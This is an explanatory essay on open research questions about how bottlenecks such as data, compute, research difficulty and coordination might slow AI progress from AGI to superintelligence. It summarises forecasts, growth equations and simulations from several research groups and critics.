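# How Much Bottlenecks Will Slow AI Progress After AGI: The Open Research Questions

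## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations hope to build one within the next decade. AI might then keep improving until it outperforms whole organisations of people, a level researchers call artificial superintelligence (ASI). That could take months or decades, or it might never happen. Much depends on bottlenecks, which are inputs that slow or stop AI progress because they cannot grow as fast as the others. Possible bottlenecks include training data, chips, electricity, experiments and governments' willingness to let development continue.

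The idea that AI might speed up its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why an explosion might not follow. Even if machines can design better machines, progress can slow down when each improvement is harder to find than the last or when some other input runs short.

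The question has recently become practical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### From AGI to ASI

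*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists seven bottlenecks that might slow AI progress after AGI, and calls the size of each an open research question. Its definitions are somewhat loose, but good enough to work with.

AGI here means a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already outperform people at many tasks while failing at others, so the first AGI will already be superhuman in many respects.

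The bar for ASI is far higher. The system has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out specialists such as AlphaGo (which plays Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins). Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. The scenario limits the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

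The Legg-Hutter score, named after two of the DeepMind report's authors, underlies both definitions. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute it, but it illustrates the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum and the human level is one point on it.

An ASI can also be a system made up of millions of copies of one model working together. ASI would therefore still be possible if individual models stopped improving at AGI level, provided that many copies can together do things that a single copy can't.

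Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to ASI. Scaling means continuing the past decade's growth in computing power, model size and data, and it is the only route with a track record to extrapolate from. New paradigms would replace today's way of training AI with something quite different, so they are nearly impossible to forecast. Collectives of agents might become more intelligent than any of their members, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. Recursive improvement means that AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does the research even better. Progress can happen on all four routes at once, and a gain on one may help on the others.

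### The seven bottlenecks

The DeepMind list runs as follows.

1. The data wall is the point at which suitable training data no longer grows as fast as training requires.
2. The economics of scaling may turn bad, if further chips, energy and data centres cost more than the resulting AI can earn.
3. The present paradigm, in which developers train a very large neural network to predict text and then refine it, may run out of steam.
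4. Research may get harder, so that each advance takes more effort than the one before.
5. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones.
6. The evaluation problem is the difficulty of producing fast and reliable feedback on general ability once AI has passed the human level.
7. Governments, companies or an alarmed public may slow AI down on purpose.

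How much each of these bottlenecks matters depends on the route to further progress. Cost may become a major bottleneck if progress relies solely on scaling, but Genewein and colleagues think it might be marginal if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. The abstraction barrier could keep every individual system from exceeding AGI level without preventing collectives of systems from doing so.

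The list is probably incomplete, as Genewein and colleagues concede. Chan and colleagues name four frictions on automated AI research, two of which have no separate entry among the seven. One is the set of tasks that AI cannot yet do, which hold up the rest of the work. The other is the time that some processes take, especially long training runs. Genewein and colleagues also assume, to keep their subject manageable, that researchers will solve AI safety well enough. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since a system that nobody can control is of limited use as a research assistant.

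### Effective compute

Forecasts of AI progress often start from effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the computation, its owner is as well off as if the number of chips had tripled. Genewein and colleagues put together its growth from three yearly factors. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar. Investment in hardware grows 2.5 times. Algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Since the three compound, they multiply:

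1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The DeepMind paper rounds this down to tenfold a year, or one doubling about every three and a half months. The rounding matters less than the uncertainty in the factor of 3, which comes from image recognition and measures how quickly the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system has fallen. A more recent estimate for modern AI models is about 6, which would make the product 22.5.

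Suppose the first AGI is so expensive that its owner can run only 1,000 copies. With tenfold growth each year, the same resources would run 10,000 copies after one year. After five years they would run 100 million, or a million that each work a hundred times as fast, even if the individual system got no smarter.

The three factors also face different bottlenecks. Spending cannot grow 2.5 times a year for long without taking up the whole economy. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5 times a year. If hardware also stopped improving, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and AI researchers alone would have to raise that rate. The term "software intelligence explosion" refers to this last case, in which better software alone produces self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of hardware.

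Effective compute is not the same as ability, though. Each tenfold increase in effective compute might improve what AI can do by the same modest amount, which would make progress slow, or ability might rise in proportion to effective compute, which would make progress exponential. Genewein and colleagues consider it impossible for now to say definitively how ability scales with effective compute.

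### What "substantial" could mean

People who call a bottleneck substantial may mean any of three things. Every step of progress might take longer by a fixed factor. Acceleration might turn into deceleration, so that each step takes longer than the one before it. Or progress might stop at some level. Distinguishing these makes much of the disagreement about life after AGI easier to follow, because an explosion is still possible if every step is slowed by a fixed factor, but not if progress decelerates.

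Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AGI writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, because the easy ideas have gone. Two AGIs write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and four AGIs write the 4.5 papers for the third in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to 8 months, when progress in the model becomes infinite.

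A bottleneck that triples the time everything takes, such as a queue for the computers on which the AGIs run their experiments, would make the doublings take 6 months, then 4.5, then about 3.4. Each would still take three quarters as long as the last, so the explosion would still happen, after 24 months instead of 8. A tenfold delay would move it to 80 months, and no fixed factor, however large, would prevent it.

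In another case, there is no queue, but research gets harder more quickly, and each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18). The workforce still only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and keep getting longer forever, which Forethought calls a fizzle.

| Doublings of software efficiency | Months, unhindered | Months, every step three times as slow | Months, papers needed triple each time |
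|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 227 |

Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take under two years in the delayed explosion and almost nineteen in the fizzle. But the fizzle is ahead for the first four doublings, so an observer who tracked only total software progress would pick the wrong case for more than a year. An observer can distinguish the two by measuring whether the doublings are getting shorter or longer.

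Progress can also be fast during a fizzle. Forethought works through a case in which software takes one month to double when AI takes over the research, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

A minimum time per step behaves differently from a fixed factor, though the two are easy to confuse. Training runs can now take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. If every doubling needed a new run and runs never got shorter, software could double at most four times a year. Sixteenfold a year is faster than effective compute grows today, but the growth rate would stay constant. So whether runs will shrink as training becomes more efficient matters more than how long they take now.

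Progress must stop in some sense, because nothing physical grows to infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in natural systems usually bend such growth curves into an S shape long before that. The useful question is how high the ceiling is. With a ceiling at five doublings, the unhindered case in the table would give a 32-fold gain in six months and then no further gain. That would still be an explosion, though a short one, and a toy model can't be used to determine whether it would carry an AGI as far as ASI.

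### The growth equation

The toy model is a special case of an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones; researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. For AI software it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the software, which one can think of as the efficiency of the best available algorithms.
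- dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises.
- R is the research input: at present mostly people with AI assistance, later perhaps AI alone.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty, an exponent of at most 1 that records how much effort goes to waste when many researchers work at once. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done.
- β (beta) records how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software has become four times as good, the same research effort improves it at only half the former percentage rate.
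- δ (delta) is a constant that fixes the units and has no influence on whether growth speeds up or slows down.

With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the percentage growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Equivalently, as Cunningham and colleagues put it, acceleration is self-sustaining when a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with all outside inputs held constant.

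The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Under steady growth, r equals the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if r is below 1. In the toy model, where no effort goes to waste and λ is 1, r is about 1.7 in the explosive case and about 0.6 in the fizzling case. Most central estimates of r for real AI research are above 1, with wide margins of error.

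R combines thinking with experiments, which use computing power, so one more term is needed. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one research input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps what the others can achieve. Better software multiplies the thinking but does not by itself add chips for experiments. If σ is low, R therefore stops keeping pace with A, and an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether computing power limits research in this way.

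All these quantities can change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect they probably will, so software progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating once some input becomes scarce. They also define "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most people do, as growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for any dramatic speed-up in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The looser sense is more useful because the strict one describes something that cannot physically happen.

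In these terms, a fixed delay is a smaller δ. Deceleration is an r below 1, or a σ low enough to break the link between R and A. The equation doesn't limit how large A can become, so anyone who expects a ceiling has to argue for it on other grounds.

### Three answers

Some people expect the bottlenecks to be minor. Forethought concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which suggests that r is above 1. It also concludes that there are plausible ways around both the shortage of computing power and the length of training runs.

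Others expect the bottlenecks to be large, and they can point to the history of other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues observe that, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required more and more research. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, considers sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. Some who share this outlook think of AI as a "normal technology", with effects about as large as the internet's.

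The remaining answer is that nobody can know yet. There is a good case for it, because a few companies hold most of the data that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues say the largest gaps are how fast algorithms improve in the laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much of the research AI does. With the data they could find, they estimate that since coding agents appeared, each additional point on an index of AI capability has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise productivity by 15%. The gain per point has been rising recently, and they describe their calculation as rough.

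People who give this answer can still find some outcomes more likely than others. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stall exactly at human level, because that would require several of the seven bottlenecks to stop progress completely. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI, and they do not rule out an intelligence explosion.

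## The case that bottlenecks will be minor

People who expect the bottlenecks to be minor usually accept that they exist, but argue that once AI can do AI research, the amount of research will grow fast enough to outweigh them. Researchers' views on this depend partly on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have a stake in those systems.

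### Researchers that run on chips

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough chips to run a great many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems. The first AI that could do all of this research might therefore do as much thinking as millions of top researchers.

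It might also start out far less efficient than that. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought replies that the compute needed to run a given AI falls quickly, since software efficiency doubles about every six months. But erasing a thousandfold handicap takes ten doublings, or five years at that pace. The reply works only if the handicap is smaller, if new chips help, or if progress has already sped up.

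Forethought's rough guess is that the extra researchers would cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. After that, the feedback loop drives further acceleration, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

The feedback loop could slow because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, or because each new generation of AI may need months of training. Forethought answers that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can reveal a lot about large systems. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought also argues that developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make the next training run a third as long and still leave a 10-fold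 gain for training a larger system.

That last answer matters because Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. If each turn takes a fixed time, no improvement per turn is large enough. Ord also describes a kind of growth that most models of the subject leave out, in which software, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A. It eventually outgrows every exponential curve but never reaches infinity. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential progress will most likely end when the loop can't get any shorter.

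This weakens the strict version of an intelligence explosion more than the version that matters in practice, since AI could improve enormously before the loop reaches its minimum length. Ord also points out that the usual models are too cautious in one respect, because they include AI getting cheaper to run but omit the option of making it smarter.

Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it, but says nobody can be confident either way. Its best guess for r on fixed hardware runs from about 0.5 to 2, which includes both fizzles and explosions. Companies will keep buying chips, though, which makes rapid progress more likely than the fixed-hardware argument implies.

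### Three years of progress in one

The best-known attempt to estimate how fast software progress might be is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It models an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. A simulation then advances the software one doubling at a time while hardware stays fixed. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Forethought repeatedly draws them at random from the ranges below and counts the outcomes.

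| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. Forethought rounds these figures to about 60% and 20% and does not trust them to be more precise than that. A "year of progress" means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress.

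The forecasts depend most on the initial speed-up and less on an explosion. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Forethought also assumes that r declines as software nears its limits, so this slight acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to those limits.

One can check this by fixing r at 1 and removing the limits, so that progress speeds up once and then keeps a constant pace. Three years of progress then fit into one if the initial speed-up is at least 6, and ten years fit if it is at least 20. Forethought's distribution for the initial speed-up is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Under that distribution, the speed-up is at least 6 about 60% of the time and at least 20 about 17% of the time. These probabilities almost exactly match the published forecasts, so the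 runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down in the full simulation must roughly cancel out.

So both forecasts require the initial jump, but neither requires progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A low r still matters, because with the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings about a year and a half of progress if r is 0.6, compared with four years if r is 1.

The evidence for the jump is thin. Forethought cites a survey of five researchers, who guessed that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that implies a speed-up of 10 times for software. When the same researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. It assumes that having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8 times,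 because they get in each other's way and share the same chips, and that thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Forethought settled on a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

Both the formula and the simulation set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. This means more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though each lost experiment takes more thinking to replace than the last. If σ is below 1, most of the 900-fold increase in thinking may be wasted, which would make the initial speed-up smaller.

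Forethought says its estimate of the distance to the limits of software is guesswork. The estimate hardly affects the three-year forecast, because even the lowest value leaves room for six years of progress. But only 60% of the draws leave room for ten years, so it does matter for the ten-year forecast. Forethought also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

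Two variants of the simulation give similar results. In one, training runs must get shorter whenever progress speeds up, which typically uses up about one software doubling in six. The chances barely change, to 57% and 19%. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually, and the chances are 59% and 32%. The 32% is probably higher because Forethought used more favourable inputs in that variant.

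Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper, qualified its forecasts in September 2026 in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, though the paper still gave the original forecasts in late October. Davidson concedes that forecasts of a software explosion, including his own, were too aggressive if the quality of training data becomes much harder to improve once AI surpasses human experts. He expects the delay to be fairly minor and would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

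A twofold delay would still lower the forecasts substantially. In the simplified version with r at 1, the chance of three years of AI progress in one year falls from 60% to about 35%, and ten years in one becomes impossible because even the highest initial speed-up yields only eight.

Davidson also concedes that software progress may have relied on scale-dependent algorithms, which help mainly when developers train models with a lot of computing power. If software progress would have been half as fast without growing computing power, r is half as large, which Davidson thinks "could very plausibly block" an explosion. But the median of 1.2 already includes a discount of nearly that size for fixed hardware, so halving it again might count the same problem twice.

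### Would AI stall at human level?

Genewein and colleagues make a milder case that doesn't rely on acceleration. They name a possible counter to each of their seven bottlenecks. One bottleneck is the growing difficulty of research. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people is slow and expensive. If the researchers were AIs and effective compute grew tenfold a year, their owner could run 18 times as many after about fifteen months, or about two years without any growth in spending on chips. Genewein and colleagues therefore think this bottleneck may be only a minor friction, provided AI becomes good enough to do useful research. They note that the argument covers only the thinking part of research, since AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

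Their argument against a stall is similar. Even if individual AIs stopped improving at human level, their owners could run more of them as computing got cheaper. By a cautious estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups of human-level AIs would probably exceed human organisations, at least in the quantity of work they could do. AI would stay at human level only if something stopped individual systems from improving and also kept groups of them from growing or from achieving more as they grew.

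They forecast, with low confidence, either a levelling-off before AGI or a fairly smooth passage into weak ASI, and they don't say which is likelier. Once AGI has been reached, the first possibility is ruled out, so under this forecast a smooth passage is likelier than a stall. The forecast also assumes that no intelligence explosion makes the passage faster.

The argument has merit, but one weakness is that bottlenecks may be correlated. Suppose progress would stall only if two hard bottlenecks were both real, and each has a one in four chance of being real. The chance that both are real is one in sixteen if they are independent, but it can be as high as one in four if they have the same cause.

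Several of the DeepMind team's counters to bottlenecks depend on computing power. Developers need it to generate artificial training data, to run additional AI researchers and to run large groups of AIs, so a shortage of chips or electricity would weaken all of these at once. Several counters also depend on reliable feedback, because AI can't learn much from its own output, or improve its successors, without a reliable way to tell good results from bad. But a single advance can also ease several bottlenecks. An algorithm that learned from far less data would push back the data wall and make training cheaper.

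The other weakness is that "exactly at human level" covers very few of the points where progress could stop. An AI whose ability levelled off at that of a brilliant scientist would have passed human level but still be far from ASI.

Bottlenecks could delay ASI by decades without stopping progress completely. If three bottlenecks each slow progress threefold and their effects multiply, a transition from AGI to ASI that would have taken two years would take 54. The DeepMind argument makes a permanent stall at AGI unlikely, but it gives little reason to expect ASI within years of AGI instead of decades.

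### What the opponents deny

The case for minor bottlenecks also depends on several claims all being true. The first is that AI can take over all of the research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) supports this by observing that much of an AI researcher's work is tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. AI could already handle tasks of that length in the spring of 2026. Opponents reply that the tasks AI can't do will limit how fast research goes, however few remain.

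They also doubt that r is above 1 or will stay there, and that thinking can replace experiments as easily as Forethought assumes. Past software progress may be a poor guide to either question. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of this progress might come from better data, and much of the measured efficiency gain from a few algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. If so, clever ideas contributed less than the record suggests, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less. But Epoch AI also considers some of the estimates in this debate too conservative.

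Davidson expects research on new kinds of models to solve any shortage of data. "The market economy will find a way," he says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, disagrees. He argues that AI needs data to master that research, so a lack of data would slow it.

Some opponents think that AI trained on human concepts will reach a limit long before the six to sixteen years of further progress that Forethought allows for. Others expect shortages of chips, electricity or money, which would weaken any forecast that relies on more than software. Forethought's simulation also leaves out people who might want to go slower to understand a new system, check that it is safe or get legal advice.

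## The case that bottlenecks will be large

Few people who expect large bottlenecks deny that AI already speeds up AI research. They doubt that each speed-up will keep leading to further speed-ups. Some think each step of progress will take longer than the last, even with AI doing the work. Others expect fast growth, but only after a long wait for chips, factories and customers to catch up. Fewer predict that progress will stop permanently at human level.

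### Losses at every turn

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, argues that AI could improve itself but lose too much of the gain along the way to cause an explosion. He names three conditions for an explosion: AI must be able to build its own successors, each successor must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and no new friction may slow the loop. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

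Part of the friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error when it predicts text. A lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and building a leading model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse. In post-training, the refinement that follows a model's first training on text, Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also remembers earlier excitement about automating AI research. While he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, many researchers hoped that automated searches would find better model designs, but those searches never changed his job.

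An experiment from the summer of 2026 supports Lambert here. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) describes how researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest, because they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. This is evidence about the models of one summer, and models change quickly. It also bears more on how soon AGI arrives than on what happens afterwards, since an AI that makes these mistakes can't yet replace a researcher.

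The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks the narrowness matters less than it seems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that many measures of general progress are easy to check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. If he is right, AI could do a lot of useful research by improving models' scores on these measures, even without a great researcher's intuition.

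*Lossy self-improvement* treats crowding as the most serious loss. A company may have 10,000 AI workers in a data centre, but it can't usefully put them all on one problem, because copies of similar models have similar ideas and people still have to supervise them. A researcher gains a great deal from using three or four agents. Some gain more from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day to assign, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. He compares this to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be divided among workers limits how much adding workers can speed it up.

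Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason why crowding might matter more in future. Methods for coordinating many researchers have usually improved fast enough that progress was limited more by the number of researchers than by coordination. If automation suddenly supplies huge numbers of researchers, coordination could become the tighter limit.

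The growth equation shows how much depends on this. Lambert thinks extra agents will eventually add almost nothing, which would push the parallelisation penalty, λ, towards zero. At λ = 0 the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and A rises in a straight line. This would fit Lambert's forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, so the growth rate still falls.

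But milder losses don't have this effect. At λ = 0.5, progress still accelerates if β is below 0.5, and the explosion in Forethought's toy model still happens even though ideas get harder to find. So Lambert has to show that the gains from extra agents run out, not only that self-improvement is lossy. If AI got better at dividing up work, more agents could be added before those gains ran out. Smarter AI could also keep progress going with the same number of agents.

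Lambert also expects friction because people will keep deciding which projects get computing power, however good the models become. In March 2026 he thought this would slow progress only slightly. By September, writing about recursive self-improvement in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he called resources and politics a major factor in building strong models.

He predicts that progress will slow, though he thinks AI may still meet some common definitions of AGI along the way. He would change his mind if AI used imagination to make a foundational breakthrough, rather than many small improvements. Faster experiments alone wouldn't persuade him, because he already expects AI to make the cycle of designing and testing them ten times faster. He doubts that AI will speed up forming hypotheses and building intuition as much.

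Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025) suggested another sign to watch, which is how companies divide computing power between research and customers. If a little more research reliably brought extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research, but Lambert expected its share to shrink as customers' share grew. The split has become harder to interpret because running AI is now part of doing research. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI notes that spending by OpenAI's researchers on the company's coding agent was doubling every month. Even so, Denain didn't consider the companies' published figures strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was near.

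People can share Lambert's technical views and still expect ASI fairly soon. In September 2026 Lambert agreed with a podcast discussion between the AI researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. As he sums it up, today's methods solve problems that people know how to state, but they don't generalise especially well to unknown, harder ones. He was surprised by how soon the three expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work. Schulman said three to four years, Millidge about five for the areas that companies focus on, and O'Neill five to ten.

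### The missing acceleration

Lambert argues mostly from how research works, while the futurist Ramez Naam relies more on measurements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation is much less discouraging. They estimate a 9% gain, which would have to be only about 1.7 times larger to reach their threshold of 15%. If the two estimates measure the same thing, at least one is far off. Naam says he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

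Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's case as four claims:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of AI research.
- Each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- AI progress has not yet accelerated.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that many agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. His argument is similar to Lambert's point about crowding.

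The estimate of 5 to 10 is for the current loop, in which AI does only part of the research. A better model can't speed up work it plays no part in, so the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. That can happen quickly, as Chan and colleagues' figures on largely unsupervised AI work at Anthropic show. Diminishing returns would still apply after full automation, but researchers would have to measure the loop's strength again.

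Evidence against Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated appeared within six weeks. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer invertedpassion, explains that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. In a passage that Smith quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, the pace without AI's help would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

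Outsiders can't check much of this. METR relied on Anthropic's own index of AI capability instead of the better-known public one. Anthropic was also about to go public. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic withheld the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

Still, the finding counts against Naam's claim and Lambert's April 2025 prediction of no "obvious acceleration". It is much weaker evidence against the long-run deceleration they both expect, because any useful new tool might double the pace once, while an explosion needs the pace to keep rising. If Anthropic's pace doubled again in less time, with its computing power growing no faster than before, both would struggle to explain it.

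### The burden of proof

In his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to keep accelerating through many generations of AI. Thorstad considers such sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim and thinks its supporters need to provide correspondingly good evidence.

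Several of his reasons for doubt are familiar: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and chips eventually meet physical limits. He also points to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains. But how slow those gains are depends on the scale used to measure them. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in this ratio against a fixed opponent.

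Thorstad's replies to the philosophers on the other side are more distinctive. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that the evidence for this comes from a narrow range around human ability, so it can't show that the relationship holds far above that range. Nick Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of making progress. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty mostly support some quick early gains, which may then run out.

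Thorstad allows for a period of acceleration and denies only that anyone has good grounds to expect it to last. He leans towards thinking that growth rates will eventually fall. But AI might still get from AGI to ASI without sustained acceleration if the initial jump in pace is large enough, as it is in many of Forethought's simulations.

A series of doublings, each faster than the last, would be evidence against Thorstad's view if it continued across several generations of AI and faster growth in chips or spending could not explain it. The doubling of pace at Anthropic might be the start of such a series, but it is a single data point.

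### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main bottleneck is putting AI's capabilities to use. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, since organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think slow adoption also limits how fast AI improves, because developers learn much of what they need from real use. Companies developing self-driving cars, for example, had to show that the cars worked well on some roads before they could safely collect experience on more roads.

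*AI as Normal Technology* mainly predicts delay. Its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have since clarified its scope. In late 2025 they published a statement of common ground with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the essay's outlook is therefore about the years before AGI, and it offers less guidance on the years after.

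AI adoption has been very fast inside the AI companies, as the rise in largely unsupervised AI work at Anthropic shows. These companies are probably the easiest place to introduce AI, because they build it and know its weaknesses, and because most mistakes in an experiment do little harm. A software intelligence explosion would also begin there, so slow adoption in hospitals or law firms would do little to prevent one, except by reducing the income these companies spend on chips.

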